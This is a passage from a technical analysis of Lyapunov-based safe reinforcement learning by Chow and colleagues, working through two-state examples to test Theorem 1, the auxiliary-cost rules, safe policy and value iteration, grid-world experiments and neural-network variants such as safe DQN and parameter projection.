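Suppose that $D_{\pi^*}(x_0) = d_0$. By Lemma 1, the optimum's harm is the baseline's harm plus the baseline's expected total of $\epsilon$, so

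$$d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(x_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\epsilon(X_t)\,\Big|\,x_0,\ \pi_B\Big].$$

A run has at most $\bar T$ steps, and $\epsilon(x)$ is at most $\bar T D_{\max} D_{TV}(x)$. The slack is therefore at most $\bar T^2 D_{\max} M$. But Assumption 1 requires the slack to be at least twice that:

$$2\,\bar T^2 D_{\max} M \;\le\; d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(x_0) \;\le\; \bar T^2 D_{\max} M.$$

If any harm is possible, this can hold only for $M = 0$, so the baseline must equal $\pi^*$ in every state. If several policies are optimal, the same conclusion applies to each one that uses the whole limit.

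The argument does not use the term with $\bar D$, so dropping that part of the assumption would not help. It also does not require the lemma's $\epsilon$ to be non-negative, since it uses only the expected total and an upper bound.

One might hope that $L_{\epsilon^*}$ still certifies the optimum when the assumption fails, since the estimates behind the assumption are crude. With a binding limit it cannot do so unless the baseline is already optimal. The bound $\epsilon^*$ is at least twice $\epsilon$ in every state, so its expected total is at least twice the slack, and

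$$L_{\epsilon^*}(x_0) \;\ge\; d_0 + \big(d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(x_0)\big).$$

If the baseline leaves any of the limit $d_0$ unused, $L_{\epsilon^*}(x_0)$ exceeds $d_0$ by at least the unused amount, so $L_{\epsilon^*}$ is not a Lyapunov function. If the baseline uses the whole limit, then $L_{\epsilon^*}(x_0) \le d_0$ only if $\epsilon^*$ is zero in every state the baseline visits. The baseline then acts exactly like $\pi^*$ in those states, so it is optimal.

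This is easy to check in the two-state example, where $\bar T = 2$ and $D_{\max} = 1$, so $\epsilon^*$ is four times the difference between the two policies' shortcut probabilities. The optimal policy is $(1,0)$ and the limit is 1.

| Baseline | Slack | Lemma 1 cost $\epsilon$ | Bound $\epsilon^*$ | $L_{\epsilon^*}(x_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 1 | $(1,0)$ | $(4,0)$ | 4 |
| $(0.9,0)$ | 0.1 | $(0.1,0)$ | $(0.4,0)$ | 1.3 |
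| $(0.99,0)$ | 0.01 | $(0.01,0)$ | $(0.04,0)$ | 1.03 |
| $(0.98,0.02)$ | 0.01 | $(0.02,-0.02)$ | $(0.08,0.08)$ | 1.11 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0 | $(0,0)$ | $(0,0)$ | 1 |

Only the last baseline keeps $L_{\epsilon^*}(x_0)$ within the limit. For the first three, $\epsilon^*$ at $x_0$ is eight times what the assumption's slack term allows, and this ratio stays the same as the baseline gets closer to the optimum.

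Ignoring the excess would be unsafe. With the baseline $(0.98, 0.02)$, the constraints derived from $L_{\epsilon^*}$ permit any $p$, and any $q$ up to 0.1, so they would admit $(1, 0.1)$, whose expected harm is 1.05 units.

A tighter bound would have the same problem. When the limit binds, the lemma's $\epsilon$ already uses all the slack, so any auxiliary cost that is at least as large in every state, and larger in some state the baseline visits, pushes $L(x_0)$ above $d_0$.

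When $\pi^*$ leaves part of the limit unused, Theorem 1 does apply to some baselines that are not optimal. With a limit of 2 in the two-state example, the best policy takes both shortcuts and does 1.5 units of harm. Here $\bar D = 1.5$, and the assumption holds if the baseline takes each shortcut with probability at least $27/28$, or about 96 percent. Theorem 1 then guarantees that the certified set contains the optimal policy, but an agent that ignored the limit would choose the same policy.

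When the limit raises the lowest achievable task cost, the best safe policy $\pi^*$ generally uses all of the limit. In these problems, Theorem 1 guarantees recovery of $\pi^*$ only if the baseline is already $\pi^*$.

### The case for the weaker claim

Chow and colleagues claim optimality only "under certain technical assumptions", and they acknowledge that Assumption 1 is hard to verify because it requires a good estimate of the distance to an unknown policy. They describe the assumption as characterising "the maximum allowable distance" between the two policies, which suggests that the condition is necessary, but Theorem 1 shows only that it is sufficient.

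The difference favours their wider approach. The cautious baseline in the two-state example fails Assumption 1 by a wide margin, yet the auxiliary cost $(1,0)$ admits the optimum. The negative result rules out $L_{\epsilon^*}$, but not every $L_\epsilon$, as a way of reaching a new optimum under a binding limit. It also does not affect safety, because any non-negative auxiliary cost whose expected total stays within the slack gives a valid Lyapunov function, wherever the optimum is.

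In their algorithms, Chow and colleagues replace $\epsilon^*$ with a cost computed from the baseline. They improve the policy, make the result the new baseline, and compute the cost again. They justify this by arguing that once the current policy is sufficiently close to an optimal one, Theorem 1 implies that the certified set contains an optimal policy. The preprint introduces this conclusion with "one concludes", and the published paper uses the more cautious "one may conclude".

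Even the cautious wording is too strong. Theorem 1 concerns $L_{\epsilon^*}$, not the function that the algorithms compute. When the limit is binding, the theorem's assumption holds only once the current policy is already optimal, so the theorem cannot explain how the algorithm reaches an optimal policy. Repeated updates may still work well in practice. Chow and colleagues report that their algorithms often return near-optimal policies, but they state explicitly that optimality is not guaranteed.

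The assumptions also troubled the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published it. One reviewer objected that closeness to the optimum was "not verifiable computationally". After reading the reply from Chow and colleagues, this reviewer was still torn by "the strong assumptions needed" but recommended accepting the paper.

Another reviewer questioned the bound $\bar T$ on the length of every run. If this bound holds with certainty for every stationary policy, then no run can visit the same state twice, because a policy that can return to a state once can do so any number of times. An agent on the grid can cross the same square twice, so the reviewer thought the experiments violated the assumption. The published version defends the bound as standard in problems where every policy eventually reaches an end state.

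Adding a step counter to the state repairs the model, but it turns 625 squares into as many as 125,000 states, and the baseline would have to match the optimum in all of them. Alternatively, $\bar T$ can bound only the expected length of a run, from any state and under any policy. The proof that the baseline must already be optimal still works, because it uses only expected totals.

### "Without loss of optimality"

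In the main text of their 2019 paper on continuous control, Chow and colleagues restate the result without the assumption. They write that, by Theorem 1 of the earlier paper, the required Lyapunov function has the form $L_\epsilon$ for a specific $\epsilon \ge 0$ "without loss of optimality". They describe this $\epsilon$ as tracking the largest constraint budget available for improving the baseline into $\pi^*$.

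The phrase is correct on one reading. Every Lyapunov function for the baseline has the form $L_\epsilon$ with $\epsilon \ge 0$, so an agent that considers only functions of this form does not miss any. If one of them certifies an optimal policy, some non-negative auxiliary cost produces that function.

But the sentence directly follows the statement that the goal is a Lyapunov function whose certified set contains an optimal policy, and it refers to the function that meets this goal. Read that way, it means that such a function exists for every safe baseline. The 2018 paper does not prove this. Its Lemma 1 allows $\epsilon$ to be negative, and its Theorem 1 requires the baseline to be close to the optimum.

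The appendix of the 2019 paper states the result more carefully. It repeats the claim about the form of the function, but gives the closeness condition separately as what $L_{\epsilon^*}$ needs to certify an optimal policy, and notes that the condition is hard to verify. Costs are discounted in this version, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $\bar T$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a slack of 5 and a harm of at most 1 per step, the condition lets the policies differ by at most 0.025 percent in any state.

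With discounting, the theorem still has the problem with binding limits. The slack is at most $D_{\max}M/(1-\gamma)^2$, but the condition again requires it to be at least twice that bound.

The stronger reading is false even if we choose $\epsilon$ knowing the optimal policy. In the two-state example, no Lyapunov function for the baseline $(0,1)$ certifies the optimal policy, so no non-negative auxiliary cost can produce one that does.

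## Choosing the auxiliary cost: safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

An agent that does not know the optimal policy has to choose the auxiliary cost $\epsilon$ using only the baseline, the transition probabilities and the slack. Chow and colleagues choose the largest $\epsilon$ that the slack allows, reasoning that a larger $\epsilon$ gives a larger certified set, which is more likely to contain an optimal policy. Two dynamic-programming algorithms recompute $\epsilon$ as they improve the baseline, and every policy they produce is safe. The quality of the final policy depends on how the algorithm divides the slack in each round. In the two-state example, neither of the paper's two ways of dividing it reaches the optimal policy.

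### Dividing the slack with a linear program

Auxiliary costs have no natural order of size, since one may be higher than another in some states and lower in others. Chow and colleagues compare them by their sum over all states. Let $N_B(x)$ be the expected number of visits to $x$ in a run that starts at $x_0$ and follows the baseline. The auxiliary cost is then the solution of the linear program

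$$\max_{\epsilon \ge 0}\ \sum_x \epsilon(x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x N_B(x)\,\epsilon(x) \le d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(x_0).$$

The sum in the constraint is the baseline's expected total auxiliary cost, so this is the slack condition from before.

One can solve the program by hand. A unit of auxiliary cost adds 1 to the objective wherever it goes, but in state $x$ it uses up $N_B(x)$ units of slack. The cheapest place for it is the state $\underline{x}$ that the baseline visits least, so all the slack goes there:

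$$\epsilon(\underline{x}) = \frac{d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{N_B(\underline{x})}, \qquad \epsilon(x) = 0 \ \text{ in every other state}.$$

This is an odd way to allocate a safety allowance, because it lets the agent take extra risk only in the state that the baseline policy hardly ever visits. The program does not include the task cost, although the right division of the limit depends on it.

The auxiliary cost $\epsilon(\underline{x})$ can also exceed the harm that the agent could possibly do. On the grid that Chow and colleagues used, the agent slips to a random neighbouring square 5 percent of the time, so it slips to any particular neighbour about 1.25 percent of the time. Suppose the baseline can reach some square only by five particular slips in a row. It then gets there in about three of every ten billion runs. With a slack of 5 obstacle hits, the program would set the auxiliary cost of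 that square to about 16 billion hits, even though no run can last longer than 200 steps.

The solution also depends on how we describe the problem. Suppose we split $x_1$ in the two-state example into two identical states, each of which the agent reaches a quarter of the time. Starting from the cautious baseline, the program now puts all the slack in one copy, so the agent may take the shortcut there but not in the other. The task cost after one round is 2.25, compared with 2 without the split.

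### The constant alternative

Chow and colleagues also consider an auxiliary cost that is the same in every state. The expected visits to all states add up to the expected length of a run, so the largest constant that fits within the slack is

$$\epsilon = \frac{d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(x_0)}{\mathbb{E}[T \mid x_0, \pi_B]}.$$

If the expected length takes too much computation, the time-out $\bar T$ can replace it, but this leaves some slack unused. In their 2019 paper on continuous control, Chow and colleagues discount costs and set the auxiliary cost to $(1-\gamma)$ times the slack. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a slack of 5, the auxiliary cost is 0.05 units per step.

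A reviewer of the 2018 paper by Chow and colleagues asked whether the auxiliary cost has to be constant, but safety does not require this. A constant cost resembles the older step-wise rule, which gives every step an equal part of the limit, except that it divides only the slack. A state can also use budget that other states leave unused, because the Lyapunov constraint accounts for the next state.

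### A larger auxiliary cost can shrink the certified set

The argument for the linear program depends on a claim in the 2018 paper that also appears in the 2019 paper: "The larger the $\tilde\epsilon$, the larger the set of policies". This is true in the two-state example, where the agent's actions do not affect the next state, but it is false once actions affect the next state.

Suppose an agent starts in state $u$ and can move to $y$ or $z$. Either move results in half a unit of harm and ends the run. The task cost is 1 through $y$ and 3 through $z$. The limit on harm is 1, and the baseline always goes to $z$, which leaves a slack of $1/2$.

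With no auxiliary cost, $L$ is $1/2$ in all three states. The agent may split its moves between $y$ and $z$ in any way, so the certified set already contains the best policy, which always goes to $y$. Now raise $\epsilon(y)$ from 0 to 1. This raises $L(y)$ to 1.5 and leaves $L(u)$ and $L(z)$ as they were, because the baseline never visits $y$. If the agent goes to $y$ with probability $r$, its constraint at $u$ becomes

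$$r \cdot 1.5 + (1-r)\cdot 0.5 \le 0.5,$$

which holds only for $r = 0$. The larger auxiliary cost has removed every policy except the baseline.

Raising $\epsilon$ in a state loosens the constraint there, but it also raises $L$ there, which gives every action leading to that state a higher score. The second effect counteracts the first, and can easily be larger if the agent would gain by visiting the state more often than the baseline does.

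The linear program also has no maximum in this example. Because the baseline never visits $y$, raising $\epsilon(y)$ uses no slack, so the sum can grow without limit and the formula for the solution divides by zero. A maximum exists only if the baseline visits every state. Chow and colleagues write that the program always has a solution when the baseline is safe, because $\epsilon = 0$ satisfies its constraints, but this shows only that the program is feasible.

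A baseline that visits $y$ occasionally does hardly better. If it goes there in 1 percent of runs, the program sets $\epsilon(y) = 0.5/0.01 = 50$. This gives $L(y) = 50.5$ and $L(u) = 1$, so the agent may go to $y$ in at most 1 percent of runs, the same as the baseline. Repeating the calculation gives the same limit. The agent keeps a task cost of 2.98, although a policy with a task cost of 1 does no more harm.

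The constant cost adds $1/4$ in each state, so $L(y)$ and $L(z)$ stay equal and the agent can switch to $y$ at once. It has a mild version of the same fault, though. It raises $L(x)$ in proportion to the number of steps the baseline would still take from $x$, which makes longer routes look more harmful than they are. If the route through $y$ took three steps after $u$ instead of one, with the same total harm, the agent could at first go to $y$ only half the time. A second round, with the new policy as the baseline, would remove this restriction.

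### Safe policy iteration

Ordinary policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it in each state. Safe policy iteration does the same, but it restricts each improvement to a certified set built around the current policy. It starts from a safe policy $\pi_0$, and round $k$ has three steps:

1. Treat $\pi_k$ as the baseline. Compute its slack, choose the auxiliary cost $\epsilon_k$, and compute the Lyapunov function $L_k$, which is the expected total of $d + \epsilon_k$ under $\pi_k$.
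2. Compute the expected task cost $C_{\pi_k}(x)$ from every state.
3. In each state, find the action probabilities that minimise $T_{\pi,c}[C_{\pi_k}](x)$ among those that satisfy the Lyapunov constraint for $L_k$. Together they form $\pi_{k+1}$.

Chow and colleagues prove three properties. The first is that if the starting policy is safe, every later policy is also safe, because $\pi_{k+1}$ comes from the certified set of a Lyapunov function for $\pi_k$.

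The second property is that the task cost never rises. Keeping $\pi_k$ is always an option in step 3, so the minimising choice satisfies $T_{\pi_{k+1},c}[C_{\pi_k}](x) \le C_{\pi_k}(x)$ in every state. Applying the monotone operator $T_{\pi_{k+1},c}$ repeatedly gives $C_{\pi_{k+1}}(x) \le C_{\pi_k}(x)$, by the same chain of inequalities that proved safety. This holds for every state, not only $x_0$.

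The task costs converge because they never rise and cannot fall below zero. The policies might still alternate between several that tie. The third property is that the policies also converge if one adds a strictly concave term to the linear program and a strictly convex one to the policy step. A reviewer asked whether these regularisers change the solution or only break ties. A footnote in the published version states that they are mainly for breaking ties and suggests an entropy term with a small weight.

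Such a term can interfere with the second property. Entropy rewards randomness, so an agent that always takes the shortcut at $x_1$ would start to take the detour occasionally, and its task cost would rise. The detour's probability is negligible with a weight of 0.1 (about 0.005 percent), but it is 27 percent with a weight of 1.

None of these properties guarantees that the final policy is optimal. In the preprint's appendix, the bound on the optimality gap is $\bar T C_{\max}$ minus both the starting policy's task cost and a sum of guaranteed improvements, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest task cost of one step. This formula is wrong for costs, though it would make sense for rewards, where the gap is at most the largest conceivable total minus the total achieved. In the two-state example, $\bar T C_{\max} = 4$ and the cautious baseline costs 2.5, so before any improvement the formula gives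 a bound of 1.5, but the true gap is 2.

### Both rules stall in the two-state example

The cautious baseline $(0,0)$ has a slack of 1. It visits $x_0$ once per run and $x_1$ in half of the runs, so the linear program puts all the slack at $x_1$ and gives $\epsilon = (0,2)$. The conditions $p \le p_B + \epsilon(x_0)$ and $q \le q_B + \epsilon(x_1)$ rule out the shortcut at $x_0$ and allow the one at $x_1$ without restriction, so the new policy is $(0,1)$.

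The constant rule divides the slack by the expected length of 1.5 steps and gives $\epsilon = 2/3$ in both states, so the new policy is $(2/3, 2/3)$. The last row of the table shows the ideal auxiliary cost, but choosing it requires knowing the optimum.

| Choice of $\epsilon$ | First $\epsilon$ | New policy | Task cost $C$ | Slack left | Next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | $(0,2)$ | $(0,1)$ | 2 | 0.5 | no change |
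| Constant | $(2/3,2/3)$ | $(2/3,2/3)$ | 0.83 | 0 | no change |
| Ideal | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | 0.5 | 0 | no change |

With the linear program, the policy stops improving even though half the limit is unused. The new policy still visits $x_1$ least, so the second round and every later one give $\epsilon = (0,1)$. This assigns the remaining slack to $x_1$, where the agent already takes every shortcut. Setting the detour cost at $x_1$ to 5 moves the optimum to $(1/2,1)$, but the program still produces $(0,1)$, at twice the optimal cost.

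With the constant rule, the agent stalls because the slack is gone. The auxiliary cost is then zero, so $L$ is the current policy's own harm and every certified policy satisfies $D_\pi(x) \le D_{\pi_k}(x)$ in every state. The expected harm from a state may fall but not rise. To reach the optimum, the agent would have to take more risk at $x_0$ and less at $x_1$ in the same round, and the constraint at $x_0$ forbids its half of the exchange. (No Lyapunov function certifies both policies, since each uses the whole limit and they do different amounts of harm from $x_1$.)

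The agent could safely make the exchange in two rounds, first giving up the shortcut at $x_1$, which would free a third of the limit, and then using that third at $x_0$. But the algorithm's second property rules out the first round, because giving up the shortcut raises the task cost from $x_1$, and policy iteration never raises the task cost from any state.

The optimum therefore becomes unreachable earlier than one would expect from the loss of slack. Under the optimal policy, the task cost from $x_1$ is 1. Once a policy takes the shortcut there with any positive probability, that cost falls below 1 and can never return to it, so no later choice of $\epsilon$ can recover the optimum. Both of the paper's rules produce such a policy in the first round.

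For the same reason, a better starting policy can lead to a worse final one. The baseline $(0,1/2)$ has a task cost of 2.25, lower than the cautious baseline's 2.5. From this baseline, the constant rule sets $\epsilon = 1/2$ and leads to $(1/2,1)$, where improvement stops at a task cost of 1 instead of 0.83.

Replacing the expected length by the time-out of 2 slows the iteration without changing its limit. From the cautious baseline, the first round gives $(1/2,1/2)$, and each round uses three quarters of the remaining slack, so the policies approach $(2/3,2/3)$ but never reach it. The theory of ordinary policy iteration, from which Chow and colleagues cite a finite worst-case number of rounds, does not carry over directly because the certified set changes each round.

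The safe policy iteration of Satija and colleagues needs no auxiliary cost. Some of its updates have analytical solutions, so they don't require solving an optimization problem at each state. However, the method has the same difficulty once no slack remains.

### Safe value iteration

Ordinary value iteration skips the full evaluation of each policy and refines a running estimate instead. In the safe version, the estimate $Q_k(x,a)$ stands for the expected task cost of taking action $a$ in state $x$ and continuing sensibly afterwards. The algorithm starts with any guess $Q_0$ and with the starting policy's own harm as the Lyapunov function. Each round then does the following:

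1. In each state, choose the permitted action probabilities with the lowest average $Q_k$. These form the policy $\pi_k$.
2. Update the estimate one step:
$$Q_{k+1}(x,a) = c(x,a) + \sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\sum_{a'}\pi_k(a'|x')\,Q_k(x',a').$$
3. Treat $\pi_k$ as the new baseline, choose its auxiliary cost, and compute the next Lyapunov function.

The third step still requires the exact expected harm of $\pi_k$ from every state, so the algorithm avoids a full evaluation of the task cost but not of the harm.

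Every policy is safe for the same reason as before, but the task cost may rise. Early on, $Q_k$ can be very inaccurate, which can lead the agent to abandon a good policy that it cannot recover later.

Suppose the algorithm starts at the optimum $(1,0)$ with $Q_0 = 0$ everywhere, so all actions look equally good. If it breaks the tie in favor of the detours, $\pi_0$ is the cautious baseline. The estimates improve from there, but the linear program leads to $(0,1)$, and the task cost rises from 0.5 to 2. With the constant rule, it rises to 0.83. Safe policy iteration would have stayed at the optimum.

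Chow and colleagues also claim that safe value iteration converges, but their proof shows less. They compare the estimate after $K$ rounds with the cost of a run that uses the policies from those rounds, one per step, and show that the effect of the initial guess vanishes as $K$ grows. This doesn't establish that the policies converge, because each round can also change which policies the next one permits.

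### The planning test

The guarantees provide little information about how good the final policies are, so that evidence has to come from experiments. Chow and colleagues tested both algorithms with known transition probabilities on the 25-by-25 grid, with its limit of 5 expected hits and time-out of 200 steps. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach a randomly placed destination on the opposite side. The reward is −1 for each move and 1,000 for arrival, and each step on an obstacle does one unit of harm. With probability 0.05, the agent moves to a random neighbouring square instead of the chosen one.

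They varied the share of squares with obstacles from 0 to 0.5 and averaged each result over 20 trials. All methods started from a policy that minimises harm. The comparison included the exact linear program, the Lagrangian method, and the two older local rules, each run with both value iteration and policy iteration.

| Method | Within the limit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | at every density | good at every density |
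| Safe value iteration | at every density | near-optimal with few obstacles, worse with many |
| Step-wise rule | yes | close to the starting policy |
| Clipped surrogate | yes | close to the starting policy |
| Lagrangian method | not at high densities | near-optimal in most settings |

Chow and colleagues attribute the decline of safe value iteration and the Lagrangian method's violations to numerical instability. They do not say what causes the instability, or whether the tests used the linear program's solution or the constant. The pseudocode uses the linear program, whose enormous auxiliary costs in rarely visited squares would be one plausible source of the instability.

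The safety results match the theory. With known transition probabilities and exact arithmetic, the Lyapunov algorithms and the two older rules cannot exceed the limit, so this part of the test mainly checks the implementation. The returns are more informative because they show that safe policy iteration can greatly improve a cautious policy where the older rules barely do, and that it can still produce a good result when it stalls.

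Its distance from the optimum is harder to judge, because the paper presents the returns as curves and gives no figures for the gap to the exact solution. The return also depends mostly on whether the agent reaches its destination. The longest direct trip takes 48 moves and earns 952. A route twice as long earns 904, about 5 percent less, so a policy could waste half its moves and still look close to optimal.

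The limit hardly matters at low densities. If obstacles cover a tenth of the squares, an agent that ignored them on a 48-move trip would hit about 4.8 on average, which is within the limit. The choice of Lyapunov function matters less when the limit does not bind, so these settings are an easy test. The denser grids are harder, but their obstacles are scattered at random, so a unit of harm presumably saves a similar number of moves in most places. That suits a rule that spreads the slack evenly. The two-state example is difficult for the same rule because a unit of harm is twice as useful in one state as in the other. A grid with a few valuable shortcuts through dangerous areas would have tested the rule better.

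Chow and colleagues measured running times on a larger grid of 60 by 60 squares. One round of either algorithm took about 25 seconds with the linear programming routine in SciPy, an open-source library.

| Method | Rounds | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | about 60 | about 25 minutes |
| Safe value iteration | about 200 | about 83 minutes |
| Exact linear program | – | over 2.6 hours (9,500 seconds) |

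Safe policy iteration was thus about six times as fast as the exact method, and safe value iteration about twice as fast. The paper's complexity formulas, which ignore constant factors, suggest a speedup of about 240 times for safe policy iteration. The measured times depend heavily on the software. A specialised routine could much more quickly solve the 3,600 programs with four unknowns in each round, and a solver that takes advantage of how few squares each equation involves could also speed up the exact program.

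The reviewers doubted that the experiments were large enough. One called the algorithms "still very computationally expensive" even on a grid, and another asked for a standard control task such as balancing a pole on a cart. A third wanted a comparison with other methods of safe policy improvement, which guarantee that each new policy is at least as good as the last on a single objective. If that objective includes a penalty for harm, such methods might also keep a good baseline safe, though the reviewer accepted after the reply that the approaches differ. A new policy can improve on a single objective while causing more harm if it reduces task cost enough to outweigh the penalty, whereas the Lyapunov constraints limit harm separately.

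## Learning with neural networks: what remains of the guarantee

Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration compute expected harm exactly, which requires known transition probabilities and a separate number for every state. An agent that learns from camera images has neither. Chow and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to estimate the same quantities from experience. The agent still checks the Lyapunov inequality, but it uses estimated values, so a policy can pass the check and still be unsafe.

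### Safe DQN and safe DPI

The 2018 paper has two learning algorithms. Safe DQN builds on deep Q-learning (DQN), in which a network learns the expected cost of each action. Safe DPI builds on policy iteration. Both store past steps in a memory called a replay buffer and train three networks on samples from it:

- $\hat Q(x,a)$ estimates the task cost that follows action $a$ in state $x$.
- $\hat Q_D(x,a)$ estimates the harm that follows if the agent then returns to the baseline.
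- $\hat Q_T(x,a)$ estimates how many steps the run will still take in that case.

The auxiliary cost is the constant one, the slack divided by the expected length of a run, with both numbers read from the networks at $x_0$. A constant cost adds $\epsilon$ to the budget for every step that remains, so the score of an action is

$$\hat Q_L(x,a) = \hat Q_D(x,a) + \epsilon\,\hat Q_T(x,a).$$

In each sampled state, a small linear program then finds the action probabilities that minimise $\sum_a \pi(a|x)\,\hat Q(x,a)$ subject to

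$$\sum_a\big(\pi(a|x) - \pi_B(a|x)\big)\,\hat Q_L(x,a) \le \epsilon.$$

For the cautious baseline in the two-state example, accurate networks would give $\epsilon = 1/1.5 = 2/3$. At $x_0$ the detour scores $0 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1.5 = 1$ and the shortcut scores 2, so the program allows the shortcut with probability at most $2/3$. Exact planning with the constant rule gives the same limit.

The program gives probabilities only for the states in the sample. A fourth network, the policy, is trained to reproduce these probabilities and to interpolate between the sampled states. This step, called distillation, minimises the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the network's output and the program's solutions. Safe DPI can also take a partial step from the old policy towards the new one. In principle this preserves safety, because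 a mixture of two certified policies is also certified.

Safe DQN trains $\hat Q$ on the assumption that the agent will take the program's choice at the next state, as in value iteration, while Safe DPI trains it on the assumption that the agent will follow the current policy.

With many actions, the linear program becomes slow, so Chow and colleagues suggest adding an entropy term with a small weight $\tau$. The solution is then

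$$\pi(a|x) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\hat Q(x,a) + \lambda(x)\,\hat Q_L(x,a)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where a one-dimensional search finds $\lambda(x)$. (The preprint has a sign error in the equation for $\lambda(x)$. It sets the sum of the new policy's score and the permitted score to zero, where it should set their difference to zero.)

$\lambda(x)$ is a weight on harm, like the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, except that each state has its own. In the two-state example, the weights approach 2 at $x_0$ and 1 at $x_1$ as $\tau$ goes to zero. The algorithm doesn't compare the weights, although unequal weights mean that the limit on harm is badly divided between the states. In this example, moving one unit of harm from $x_1$ to $x_0$ would reduce the task cost by one.

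### How errors add up over a run

The safety proof uses the Lyapunov inequality once for each step, so an error in the inequality also counts once for each step. Suppose the agent works with an estimate $\hat L$ that is zero at the end state, and its new policy satisfies $T_{\pi,d}[\hat L](x) \le \hat L(x) + \delta$ in every other state. Repeating the argument for exact certificates gives

$$D_\pi(x_0) \le \hat L(x_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{E}[T\mid x_0,\pi].$$

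Episodes in the 2018 learning tests lasted 100 steps. An error of 0.05 obstacle hits per state could therefore add 5 hits to an episode, which equals the larger of the two limits tested.

This is a worst case, and errors of opposite sign partly cancel. But the linear program selects actions that have a low task cost and appear safe, so it tends to pick those whose harm the network underestimates rather than a random sample. In the two-state example, suppose the network estimates the extra harm of the first shortcut as 0.8 instead of 1. The program then allows $p = 5/6$ and $q = 2/3$, and the true expected harm is 1.17, above the limit of 1. An overestimate of the same size would have been safe and only raised the task cost.

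Training also reduces the average squared error over the steps in the buffer, but the bound depends on the largest error in any state the agent reaches. The baseline also changes, and $\hat Q_D$ has to be updated to fit each new one. In the 2018 tests, it had 500 training steps between changes.

Distillation adds its own error even when the scores are perfect. If, at each of 100 steps, the policy network is one percentage point more likely to step onto an obstacle than the program specified, this adds one hit per run on average, which equals the stricter limit in the tests.

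Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, object that safe DQN needs a starting policy that already satisfies the constraints, which is often unavailable in complex tasks. If this baseline is unsafe, the slack and $\epsilon$ are negative, and the constraint requires the agent to reduce its expected harm in every state. This can make the policy safe. From the unsafe policy $(5/6, 2/3)$, accurate estimates give $\epsilon = -1/9$, and the next policy can be at most $(13/18, 5/9)$, whose expected harm is exactly 1. But the agent can't reduce its harm in a state where it already does the least harm possible. With a limit of 0.5 and the baseline $(1,0)$, the constraint at $x_1$ would require a negative probability, so the program has no solution.

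### The 2018 learning tests

Chow and colleagues tested both algorithms on the 25-by-25 grid, this time without giving the agent the transition probabilities. The agent received its position in one version and an image of the whole map in the other. In each version, they limited the expected number of obstacle hits to 1 or 5. They compared the algorithms with their unconstrained forms and with a Lagrangian method whose multiplier they chose through an extensive grid search.

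The agents started from a randomised baseline, which may not have been safe. On a grid with obstacles on 30 percent of the squares, the paper's usual setting, an agent wandering at random for 100 steps would hit obstacles about 30 times. The theorem about safety in every round would not apply to such a start. The paper therefore claims only that once an algorithm found a safe policy, all its later policies remained safe.

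Safe DQN and safe DPI learned to reach the destination in all four settings, in some cases with returns similar to the unconstrained agents'. The Lagrangian agents often had lower returns and were more prone to violations during training. With position inputs and a limit of 5, they did not stay safe throughout. A version that learned its Lagrange multiplier performed similarly or worse.

These results are encouraging because the theory did not guarantee them once networks replaced exact values. But they come from one small grid world, where harm means hitting an obstacle that the agent can see and usually go around. The extra network for remaining time may also have helped for a reason unrelated to safety. Jeddi and colleagues point out that it favours policies that finish in fewer steps, and the reward on this grid is also higher for such policies.

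### Projecting the parameters

A robot arm or a steering wheel has a continuous range of actions, so the linear program would have infinitely many unknowns. In 2019 Chow and colleagues turned to two standard policy gradient methods, DDPG and PPO, which directly adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy network in the direction that lowers the task cost. DDPG can learn from old data in a replay buffer, while PPO learns only from runs of the current policy. Chow, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning.

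Their parameter projection (they call it $\theta$-projection) replaces each Lyapunov constraint with its linear approximation around the baseline's parameters $\theta_B$:

$$(\theta - \theta_B)^\top\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q_L(x,a)\big]\Big|_{\theta=\theta_B} \le \epsilon \quad\text{for every } x.$$

There are still infinitely many states, and taking the worst one makes training unstable. Chow and colleagues therefore average the constraint over states sampled from the baseline's runs. Let $g_D$ be the averaged gradient of harm, $g_C$ the gradient of the task cost, and $H$ a matrix that measures how fast the policy changes as its parameters move. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ on large changes, the update has a closed form:

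$$\theta = \theta_B - \tfrac{1}{\beta}H^{-1}(g_C + \lambda g_D), \qquad \lambda = \Big[\frac{-\beta\epsilon - g_D^\top H^{-1}g_C}{g_D^\top H^{-1}g_D}\Big]_+,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values by zero. The agent ignores harm when the unconstrained step fits within $\epsilon$, and otherwise charges just enough for it to make the step fit.

This turns out to be nearly an existing method. Achiam and colleagues had introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017. It improves a policy in small steps and predicts the harm of each new policy from the gradient at the old one. With the constant $\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(d_0 - D_{\pi_B}(x_0))$, the averaged constraint becomes

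$$D_{\pi_B}(x_0) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,(\theta-\theta_B)^\top g_D \le d_0,$$

which is CPO's constraint. Chow and colleagues present CPO, without the search that shortens a step when it fails a check, as a special case of their approach.

The Lyapunov method is meant to replace one limit on the whole run with an inequality in every state. Averaging those inequalities turns them back into one limit, so the agent may exceed $\epsilon$ in one state if it stays below $\epsilon$ in another.

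In the two-state example, averaging the constraints is an improvement. A run visits $x_0$ once and $x_1$ with probability $1/2$, so the averaged constraint is $p + q/2 \le 1$, which is the original limit. It allows the optimum $(1,0)$, which the separate constraints exclude.

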